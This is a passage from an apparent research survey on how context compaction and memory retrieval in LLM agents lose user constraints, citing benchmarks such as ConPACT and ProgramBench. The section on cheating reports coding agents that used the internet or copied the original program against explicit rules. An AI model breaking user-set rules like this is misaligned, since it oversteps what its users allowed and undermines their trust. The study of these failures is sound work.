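Mem2ActBench also gives a rough check for recency bias. Shen and colleagues grouped the tasks by the position of the earliest evidence in the history. Most systems did better with evidence from the first or last quarter than from the second. A-Mem, for example, fell from an F1 of about 36 to about 25 in the second quarter, while plain retrieval stayed above 30 throughout. If these systems simply favoured new content, they should have done worst with evidence from the first quarter.

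This does not rule out the indirect route, because the histories mix unrelated conversations and the final request need not continue the latest one. A direct test would use tasks like the conference, where each search follows from recent work, and compare the age of the notes the agent fetched with the age of those it needed. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) measures the age of fetched memories in Minecraft as "retrieval lag", the number of steps between recording an experience and retrieving it.

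### The case for plain retrieval

Elaborate memory systems often do no better than a simple search. Bao and colleagues tested RAW-RAG, which splits the original conversation into 256-token passages without first using a language model to extract facts or rewrite anything. It fetches the 128 passages closest to the question, and a reranker keeps 15. RAW-RAG beat every other memory system in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, by 0.13 to 5.53 points. On MemoryAgentBench, a version that first extracted separate facts scored 19.62 points lower.

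Zhang and Sun also compared T-Mem, which made about 2,270 language-model calls per history to build its memory, with a system that chose original messages without any such calls. On LongMemEval-S questions with evidence in several sessions, the second system scored 10.4 points higher than T-Mem with one answering model and 16.1 points higher with another.

These are good reasons to keep the user's original words. If extraction drops or distorts a rule, better search cannot recover it. But the benchmarks mostly use direct questions about the past, as *MemCog* (2026) points out of LoCoMo. One LoCoMo question asks what type of venue a couple chose for their wedding ceremony. That question names the subject to search for, whereas a request to which a dormant constraint applies may not mention the constraint's subject.

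T-Mem's results show how little LoCoMo measures this ability. Removing both sets of scene descriptions lowered T-Mem's score by 22.19 points on LoCoMo-Plus but only 0.40 on LoCoMo, so a developer who tested only on LoCoMo would have little reason to keep them. LongMemEval does include questions about preferences, and RAW-RAG answered all of them correctly, so plain retrieval can find some standing preferences. It probably does best when the request and the preference share a subject, such as a request for a film recommendation and a dislike of horror films.

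The closest match to dormant constraints in Bao and colleagues' comparison is the set of "cascade" questions in MEME, a benchmark about changing facts. In these questions, an earlier rule links two facts, so a change to one also changes the other. To answer correctly, a system needs the old value, the rule, and the change. RAW-RAG scored 4.27% with GPT-4o-mini and 3.66% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and no other memory system exceeded 9.15%.

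When the researchers supplied all the evidence, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 82.32%, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 1.83%. So missing evidence was the main obstacle for DeepSeek, while GPT-4o-mini could not apply the rules even when it had them. Bao and colleagues also examined the passages RAW-RAG retrieved for cascade questions and for questions that track a fact through several changes. The passages contained the required values for 90.53% of these questions, but contained both the values and the rules or sequence of events behind them for only 56.44%.

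## What one summary keeps and what it drops

A constraint that a summary omits is gone from the text the model reads, whereas a later search may still find one that an earlier search missed. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a single compaction loses a constraint. It uses a test suite called ConPACT, which adds a known constraint to a long history, shortens the history, and checks whether the constraint is still there.

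### How ConPACT works

The suite tests what Wang and colleagues call side constraints, which are a user's standing constraints on how a system carries out a task. They include preferences as well as strict requirements. Removing one leaves the task's goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable or preferred. In one example, a user asks an assistant to tell Sarah they will be late and, from now on, to show them a draft before sending anything. The goal is to tell Sarah, and the rule about drafts is a side constraint that also covers every later email.

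Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, three for each of five types:

| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never write the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
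| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The histories are about 100,000 tokens long, roughly 80% of a 128,000-token context window, to imitate an agent that is close to its limit. There are 50 for each of three scenarios:

| Source | Scenario | User messages per history | Conversations or runs joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People chatting with ChatGPT | 257 | 128 |
| Hermes Agent | An agent using tools | 9 | 7 |
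| OpenResearcher | An agent researching one question | 1 | 1 |

Few recorded chats are this long, so the researchers joined shorter ones on similar topics. In the standard test, they added the constraint to the user's first message, starting the constraint with "For the rest of this session". They tested each shortening method 750 times per scenario, pairing each of 15 constraints with each of 50 histories.

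The simplest method keeps only the last five turns. LLMLingua-2, a small trained model, keeps 500 tokens and deletes the rest. In the other methods, a language model writes a summary. Three open-weight models used Anthropic's default prompt. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, also used OpenClaw's Pi prompt, which requires a section headed "Constraints & Preferences". Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini with both prompts, on histories of 220,000 tokens. They limited those runs to 300 tests per scenario because of cost.

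### From retention to compliance

To measure retention, GPT-5.4 checks whether each summary still contains the constraint as an instruction. A paraphrase counts, but a vague similarity does not. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched them.

The compliance test gives gpt-oss-120b the shortened text and a new request, and the model chooses between a reply that follows the constraint and one that violates it. For the constraint about metric units, the request is for the height of Mount Everest, and the choices are 8,849 meters and 29,032 feet.

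A model that has never seen the rule will still choose meters some of the time. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction, and c_full is the rate with the full history and no constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is the rate when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, just before the request. A score of 1 means the constraint kept its full effect after compaction, and 0 means it had no more effect than if the user had never stated it.

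For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on the Hermes histories, compliance was 46.1% without the constraint, 60.7% after compaction and 98.4% at the upper bound:

ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28

The summary therefore achieved about 28% of the improvement possible from the constraint. A small score is weak evidence that the constraint survived, because shortening a history can change the model's choices even when the constraint is gone. LLMLingua-2 scored 7.5% on the same histories even though its retention was zero.

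The upper bound is also hard to reach. Even with the full history, including the constraint, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65.1% of the time, or 36% on the same scale. Compaction lowered that score to 28%.

The loss was larger when the model could write its own reply or call a tool, so multiple-choice questions may understate it. Wang and colleagues tested this with six of the constraints, excluding replies too unclear to judge. Compliance fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction, barely above the 27.8% without any constraint.

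### How many constraints survived

The table gives retention for constraints in the user's first message:

| Method | WildChat | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
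| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, which matches the mean of these 24 figures. Summaries by the open-weight models kept about 9% of the constraints, while those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The results for the last five turns are near zero because the study put the constraint in the first message.

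A heading for constraints helped in some histories but not in others. With GPT-5.4-mini, switching from Anthropic's prompt to the Pi prompt raised retention from 26.0% to 98.0% on OpenResearcher, where the constraint appears beside the research question. The same switch lowered retention from 28.3% to 6.7% on WildChat, where hundreds of other requests follow the constraint.

On WildChat, the researchers added an explicit instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The summaries still omitted most of the constraints, whereas a separate model that recorded them outside the summary kept 90.3%.

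### Constraints that users wrote themselves

The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, the reports that developers use to track bugs and requests. One was that the developer should ignore errors about sending tracing data. Each constraint came with a full record, 90,000 to 110,000 tokens long, of a coding agent's work on that issue.

No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints in this test, which did not include GPT-5.4-mini. Most methods still kept a larger share of these than of the injected constraints, and keeping the last five turns retained 17.5%. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes restated a constraint while working, which gave it another chance of being kept.

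Losing the constraints affected choices less than these figures suggest. After LLMLingua-2 removed all but 0.8% of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b still picked the compliant reply 80.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% when the researchers put the constraint back. The compliant reply may often have been the obvious one, or the earlier work in the history may have pointed to it. The test can't separate these explanations, because the agents had seen the constraints from the start and no comparable history without them exists.

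Real sessions with stronger models may also lose less. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, criticize ConPACT for relying mostly on smaller open-weight models and for cutting histories off at 100,000 tokens. In their sample of real coding sessions, 81% of 269 user constraints survived one compaction.

The two figures measure different things. ConPACT's standard test puts every constraint in the first message, while users in real sessions can state one at any point. Real constraints also concern the work in progress, whereas ConPACT might add a rule about bullet points to an unrelated history. In the WildChat histories, a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first of 128 conversations as expired, despite the words "For the rest of this session".

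But joining unrelated conversations cannot explain all the losses, because the OpenResearcher histories in the 100,000-token test are single, unbroken runs, and no open-weight model kept more than 19.6% of the constraints there. The problem also arises when a model summarizes its own work. gpt-oss-120b produced these research runs, and with Anthropic's prompt it kept 8.4% of the constraints.

The step-free rule falls between the two kinds of test. Like a ConPACT constraint, it appears only once, at the start. But it concerns the conference itself, so there is more reason to keep it in a summary than there is to keep a rule about bullet points.

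### Length, wording, repetition and type

Summaries of shorter histories lost far fewer constraints. Retention reached about 90% on the Hermes histories at 10,000 tokens, while the best open-weight result at 100,000 tokens was 36.3%. Summaries of the longer histories were only slightly longer. Those by gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt averaged 631 tokens, compared with 533 for the shorter histories, so each summary token had to cover about 159 tokens of history instead of 19.

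A shorter summary can lose constraints even when the history stays the same length. When Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, constraint survival fell from 88% to 23%.

Compacting earlier would therefore improve each summary, but the agent would also compact more often. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results do not show which schedule would keep a rule longest over a whole task.

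Users can improve a constraint's chances of surviving a summary a little through wording. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints on the Hermes histories. Beginning the constraint with "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and using both phrases raised it to 24.1%. With the Pi prompt, the model kept 24.4% of plainly worded constraints. Either phrase raised this to between 36% and 39%, and combining them gave no further gain. The organizer could improve the step-free rule's chances by calling it important, but more than half of such constraints were still lost.

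Repeating a constraint also improved retention. In tests with gpt-oss-120b on WildChat, retention rose quickly between one and ten mentions and levelled off at around 30. Some of this gain may come from position, because the researchers placed the repetitions at random. With ten random placements, the last one falls on average about 91% of the way through the history, much nearer the end than a single mention in the first message.

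Summaries dropped constraints of every type, some more often than others. Averaged over the three scenarios, they tended to keep preferences most often (36% for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt) and process rules, such as searching the web before answering, least often. But on the Hermes histories, they kept rules about information slightly more often than preferences, at 53% against 51%, and in some cases they kept action rules as rarely as process rules. Each type had only three constraints, so one unusually easy or difficult constraint could shift the averages.

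### Early and late constraints

ConPACT tests recency bias most directly by placing the same constraint in the first, middle or last user message before compaction, within the same history. If position had no effect, summaries would keep the constraint about equally often in all three cases.

Most of the model-written summaries kept the constraint more often when it came later. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on the Hermes histories, the results were:

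| Where the user stated the constraint | 100,000-token history | 50,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 36% | 59% |
| Middle message | 57% | 70% |
| Latest message | 80% | 81% |

In the longer histories, a constraint in the latest message was more than twice as likely to be kept in the summary as the same constraint in the first message. The wording and the surrounding text were identical, so this is good evidence of recency bias in these summaries. The bias comes from the summarizing model, since neither prompt includes a preference for recent instructions.

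Wang and colleagues suggest that the model better retains text close to the summary request, which comes after the history. They used the 50,000-token histories to check this. Halving the length brings the first message much closer to the request and the middle message somewhat closer, but leaves the latest message about where it was. Retention improved by 23 points for the first message, 13 points for the middle message and 1 point for the latest. If only the type or wording of a constraint mattered, shortening the history should not have helped early constraints most.

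The check does not rule out other explanations. A shorter history also has less text to fit into the summary. A constraint in the latest message is next to the current work, which both prompts ask the model to describe. The retention rate for late constraints may also have had little room to rise above 80%. A cleaner test would keep the history the same and move the request for a summary to the front.

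How full the context window is may also matter. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, a 2025 paper on how models find and use information, reports that the advantage of early text fades once the input fills more than half the window, and models then favour text nearer the end. The open-weight models in ConPACT can read about 140,000 tokens, so the longer histories fill about 71% of the window and the shorter ones about 36%. But gpt-oss-120b kept late constraints best even in the shorter histories, so how full the window is cannot be the whole explanation.

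Of the two methods that do not write summaries, LLMLingua-2 almost never kept the constraint, regardless of where it appeared. The other method, keeping the last five turns, worked best on WildChat when the constraint was in the latest user message, which always fell within those turns. It worked much less well on the Hermes histories, which average about 13 turns for each user message. An agent there may take many steps after the user's latest message, so even that message can fall outside the last five turns.

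The evidence on position is narrower than the evidence on retention overall. It covers gpt-oss-120b with two prompts and Qwen3 with one, but not Gemma 4 or GPT-5.4-mini. OpenResearcher provides no evidence on position because its histories each have only one user message. The size of the effect in the models behind today's leading agents is therefore unknown.

### Why summaries of documents often favour the beginning

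Earlier research on document summaries mostly found that models draw more on the beginning of the source, which is called lead bias, or more on both ends than on the middle. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested six models on ten collections of texts. They traced pairs of words in each summary back to the source and found that the models drew much more heavily on the first fifth than human summarizers did. When they considered only text that fitted into the context window, the first and last tenths contributed most, which gives a U-shaped curve.

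*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found a similar U-shape in accuracy. Summaries were generally more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. *ARC* (2025) reports the same U-shape for summaries of long legal cases.

On shorter texts, lead bias also appears in a newer model. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles, with each set presented in every possible order. The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant difference. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also found only a small lead bias in summaries of product reviews and interviews.

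Length probably explains part of the contrast with ConPACT. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize sets of documents with the most important ones placed first, in the middle or last. In four collections averaging about 800 to 5,800 words, putting them first or last changed faithfulness by less than one point. In a fifth, averaging about 88,000 words, faithfulness was 62.7 when they came first and 84.6 when they came last. This collection is the closest in length to ConPACT's histories and shows a similar advantage for late text. But faithfulness measures only whether a summary's statements are true to the source, so a summary that leaves out a rule can still score well.

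Which parts a summary should draw on also depends on the kind of text. News articles usually put the main points first, and Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that human summaries of news rely more on the opening. They argue that a model that does the same is not biased, because it is following the structure of the text. An agent's history has no such structure. Its opening contains the user's goal and often the standing constraints, while its end shows how far the work has progressed. A summary meant to help the agent continue needs both, but the request for the current state and next steps is mainly about the end.

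The studies also differ in what they measure. Research on documents usually measures which parts of the source a summary draws on, while ConPACT tracks whether the summary keeps a single sentence. A summary that includes the user's goal from the first message but omits the constraint beside it would show lead bias by the first measure and count as losing an early rule by the second.

The position of the request alone cannot explain the difference. Ravaut and colleagues put the request for a summary both before and after the text, and their models still favoured the opening. Models also differ. In a test where only one document in each set was relevant, Flan-UL2 favoured the end, Mistral-7B the beginning, and GPT-3.5 both. A developer would therefore need to test the model and prompt that an agent uses.

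If an agent has the bias that ConPACT found, keeping a recent tail would do little to correct it. The tail preserves the user's latest instructions, which the summary was already most likely to keep. The step-free rule lies outside the tail, in the part of the history where gpt-oss-120b lost the most constraints.

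## What repeated summarising does in real coding work

A long task may need many summaries, and an agent normally writes each new one from the previous summary and whatever has happened since. A rule left out of one summary is therefore missing from the text the agent uses to write the next. In the conference example, the agent has to keep the step-free rule through two summaries.

### Each summary builds on the last

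*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor all work this way. An agent could go back to the full transcript on disk each time, but that costs more as the history grows. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and take about 26 minutes to write. Most summaries are far shorter. A 3,000-token one would take under a minute to write, but reading the history would still cost $8 at full price.

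An agent loses the least information with a single compaction, because later ones can only discard more. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

Some agents put lost text back. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Mistral Vibe adds the user's earlier messages beside each new summary. That would bring back the step-free rule in the organizer's own words. After compaction, the software running the agent tested in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reloads files and the project's main instructions, but nothing from the conversation.

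In that test, the agent saw ten facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the researchers then deleted. The first summary included none of them. Much later, one of the agent's file searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The next two summaries included all ten, but the one after that omitted them again. The facts had little to do with the agent's work, so there was less reason to keep them in a summary than there would be to keep a rule about the task.

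### Three rules across thirty summaries

Salle and colleagues followed a task's own rules through long programming runs. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with four models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can read about a million tokens at once, and GPT-5.3-Codex can read 400,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also has a million-token window but compacted too rarely to be informative. The agents worked on three benchmarks:

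- *PaperBench* asks for code that replicates a machine-learning paper. The study used three papers.
- *ProgramBench* asks the agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The study used two programs for task scores and added a third when counting lost rules.
- *PostTrainBench* gives the agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model through further training.

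ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit a version that derives from the original or merely wraps it. These rules appear only in the user's first message. OpenCode's summary prompt contains an instruction to include constraints that should persist.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary on its own and checked for each rule. A person who labelled 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present and the person had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger than these:

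| Summary | Rules missing, out of three | Share of rules still stated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 69% |
| Tenth | 1.93 | 36% |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 | 20% |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 | 12% |

The models differed greatly. Averaged over all their summaries, the results were:

| Model | Rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
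| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

### Why the losses slow down

If every summary kept 69% of the rules in the one before it, and each loss were independent, the share left after n summaries would be 0.69ⁿ. After ten, that is under 3%. The measured share was 36%, about fourteen times as high. To get from 69% to 36% in nine further summaries, the rules must have survived each one about 93% of the time on average:

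(0.36 / 0.69)^(1/9) ≈ 0.93

One likely reason is that the first summary is the hardest for a rule to get into, because the summarizer has to pick the rule out of a history of at least 160,000 tokens. Once the rule is in a short summary, perhaps under a heading for instructions, the next summarizer can easily copy it. Lost rules can also return if the agent comes across them again, as happened with the facts in the deleted-file test.

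Averaging over different models can produce the same slowdown even if no model's rate ever changes. Suppose half the runs use a model that keeps 97% of the remaining rules at each summary, and half use one that keeps 41%. On average, 69% of the rules survive one summary and 37% survive ten, by which point nearly all the surviving rules are in runs using the first model. These rates are invented, but Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex differ in a similar way.

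The mix of models also changes along the curve, which has the opposite effect. At the lowest threshold, 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 and Opus averaged 5. Few Opus runs can have reached a thirtieth summary, so the late figures come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. The rise from 0.92 to 2.65 therefore overstates how much a typical run loses between its first and thirtieth summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 2.73 over all its summaries, which is higher than the pooled figure for the thirtieth, so it must usually have lost most of the rules early on.

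A developer can't use the pooled curve to predict what one agent will lose. Opus would probably keep most of the rules through a long run, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex would lose nearly all of them in the first few summaries.

Few coding sessions get as far as a tenth summary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Only 9.7% of the sessions compacted. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and fewer than one in ten of them reached a tenth. Compaction was more common in Codex (18.4% of sessions) than in Claude Code (4.5%), which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Codex's shorter context window. For most users, the losses in the first few summaries matter much more than those in the thirtieth.

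### Twenty project decisions over three rounds

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured those early rounds and found that the second summary did more damage than the first. They scattered 20 project decisions through a simulated conversation of 88 turns, stating each decision once. Every decision went against a common default, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, or retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. A model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarized its summary along with the new work. The averages over five runs were:

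| Round | Total compression | Decisions kept | Share of the previous round's decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 times | 91% | 91% |
| Second | 17 times | 62% | 68% |
| Third | 31 times | 46% | 74% |

With the full conversation in its prompt, the model got all 20 right. When it lost a decision, it used the usual default without any sign of doubt. Such errors are hard to notice because the defaults look sensible. For example, a retry limit of three seems reasonable unless you remember that the team chose seven.

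The test does not show how much of the loss comes from repetition, because the compression also became more severe in each round. A 31-fold compression reduces the original 23,000 characters to about 740, or 37 for each decision. Many agents allow much longer summaries. But the conversation was only a few thousand tokens long, so the decisions made up a much larger share of it than three rules do of a 160,000-token history. That may be why the first round went so well.

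Zahn and Chana also had four models from two companies compress lists of invented drug measurements. When the lists were compressed to a tenth of their original length, the models could answer between 0% and 15% of questions from them. A list of unrelated numbers contains little to cut except the numbers, so this test is weaker evidence of what happens to a handful of rules in a long history.

### Which instructions real users lose

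People who work with a coding agent add instructions as they go. Salle and colleagues' sample contained 269 user constraints from 44 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the constraints that still applied just before a compaction, then checked whether the next summary had kept them. 81% survived.

The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

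| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Add a particular element to the interface | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Leave a certain file alone | 36.8% |

The groups are small, and the first two rates correspond to 6 of 96 feature requirements and 14 of 39 process instructions. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. It reversed the order of process instructions and exclusions by loss rate, but also found that both were lost much more often than feature requirements.

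Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. That includes what to build but not which file to leave alone, because the model can keep working without knowing that. This explanation also fits ProgramBench, where the rules prohibit certain actions.

The step-free rule resembles both groups. It describes the finished plan, as a feature requirement does, but like many exclusions, it doesn't come into play until late in the task. Nothing the agent has produced by then would remind it of the rule.

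These figures cover one compaction per constraint, so they do not show how losses build up over a real session. They also come from Claude Code, not from the OpenCode setup used in the benchmark runs.

### Why task scores hardly changed

Losing the rules had little visible effect on how well the agents did their tasks. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the highest setting, the three models that compacted regularly did so only 0.7 to 2 times per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across thresholds.

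GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception. Its PaperBench score rose from 0.38 at 160,000 tokens to about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores were flat, and every model's PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

The researchers also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. PaperBench showed the clearest differences:

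| Method | What the software does | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Replaces the history with a summary by the agent's own model | GPT-5.4 0.59, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| Pruned tool output | Also clears older tool results as the agent works | Close to the plain summary for all models |
| History saved to a file | Also writes the full history to disk and gives the agent its location | GPT-5.3-Codex falls to about 0.24, others stay close |
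| Reasoning removed | Deletes the model's older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43, others do not fall |
| Smaller summarizer | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18, with no clear change for Opus |

No method beat a plain summary by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. Each PaperBench score is based on about six runs, two for each of three papers, so the comparison could have missed modest gains. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission.

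Nothing is lost when the agent can open the saved history file, but as with stored notes, it will look only if it suspects that something is missing. This may explain the result for saved history. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) make the same point about compacted history. Salle and colleagues compared the methods only on task performance, so it is unclear whether the file helped any agent recover a rule.

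Salle and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is in files, which it can reread after a compaction to work out what it was building. But a ban on using the internet leaves no trace in the code, and most scores do not depend on whether the agent obeys it. The benchmarks can therefore make compaction look safer than it is for users whose instructions exist only in the conversation.

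Two other results fit this explanation. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents that kept rewriting their working memory. After each rewrite, most models retained 92% to 100% of the values they had computed, which they needed for their next step. *No Reset* (2026) gave agents sequences of tasks without clearing their context between tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 33.6 compactions when its results got worse and 15.0 when they stayed stable, though the paper notes that harder tasks may cause both the extra compactions and the worse results. There was no such link on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, possibly because each repair starts from its own saved version of the code and needs little from earlier ones.

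Scores may also hold up only while the agent has plenty of room in its context. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 without compaction. With ordinary summaries, it solved 58.4% at a 32,000-token limit, 55.5% at 16,000 and 43.0% at 8,000. A method that shortens only original text, never summaries, solved 50.0% at 8,000 tokens. Summarizing summaries may therefore account for some of the drop, but a limit that tight also leaves little space for the work.

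### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Salle and colleagues looked for the moment when each cheating run on ProgramBench first broke a rule. They write that cheating began before the first compaction, which would mean that lost rules could not have started it. Their breakdown supports this for only one of the three models:

| Model | Cheating runs | Before any compaction | After a summary that kept the rule | After a summary that dropped it | Unclear |
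|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Both GPT models usually cheated after a summary had dropped the relevant rule. But their summaries dropped most rules most of the time, so the cheating would usually have followed a dropped rule even if losing the rule had made no difference.

A better test compares how often agents broke a rule after a summary dropped it with how often they did so after a summary kept it. In runs where the agent had not already cheated before compacting, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations involved the ban on internet access. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%).

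Both comparisons point toward harm, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). With so few violations, the tests could easily have missed a real effect. The 4,980 ProgramBench cases come from only 60 runs, so they are not independent. Half of the dropped SWE-chat constraints never became relevant again, which is another reason losing a constraint often does no harm.

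Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Relative to the average for each task, the rescored results fell from −0.03 in runs without compaction to −0.14 in runs with four to seven compactions and −0.28 in runs with 32 or more. Scores without this penalty stayed roughly flat. Runs with more compactions are longer and give the agent more time to cheat, so these results do not show that compaction caused the decline.

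### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ProgramBench count with models newer than GPT-5.4. Other kinds of tests show that newer models still have trouble continuing from a summary.

Woolford and Suzuki studied a coding session in which an agent had chosen a way to clean up copied text but had not yet built it. They restarted the session many times from just before its first compaction. Without compaction, Qwen3.8-27B followed the original plan in all 15 runs. After an ordinary summary, it followed the plan in 13 of 35. GPT-6.1 Terra, continuing the same session from a summary, followed it in none of 20. All of Terra's summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to do what the agent had decided to do.

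In this session the agent lost track of its own decision, not a user's rule, though the original plan was also closer to what the user had asked for. The agent had stated the decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizer does not see. When a different method kept all the visible messages word for word, Terra followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs, still without the reasoning. The visible history therefore held enough clues to the plan, which the summaries had lost or distorted. The researchers chose this session because compaction had already derailed it once, so the rates do not apply to coding sessions in general.

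Summaries can also change a constraint while appearing to keep it. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 35 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday tasks in simulated apps. In 29 of them, the agent went wrong by following a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 that entry had reworded the task in a way that changed its meaning. In one case, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request." The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for, even though the user's first message was still in the prompt word for word.

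These errors accumulate differently from missing rules. Each summary, whether the first in a run or a later one, contained about four plans or decisions that neither the tool results nor the previous summary supported. Only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary, but the model added new ones. Each compaction can therefore introduce a misleading instruction, even if the previous summary was accurate.

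Developers have begun to train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one model do all the coding and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The share of software problems solved ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote the summaries. Their training method, which the developers of GLM-5.2 have adopted, rewards a summary when the agent then completes the task. A summary that drops a rule earns the same reward as one that keeps it, unless the test of success checks whether the agent followed the rule.

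*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct reward for summaries that keep the agent's later actions close to what it would probably have done with the text they replaced. The comparison runs only until the next compaction. If the agent spent that whole stretch on catering, dropping the step-free rule would probably barely lower the summary's reward.

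## Constraints that are in view and still not followed

A good summary gets the step-free rule into the prompt, but the agent still has to apply it when it assigns the rooms. Models sometimes break rules that are in their prompt.

### How attention spreads over a long prompt

To produce each new token, a language model compares its current state with all the text so far. It gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

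weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model computes next. Because the total weight is fixed, every extra token reduces the weight of the others. Suppose one word of the step-free rule scores 7 and every other token scores 0. That word gets 52% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 400,000-token prompt.

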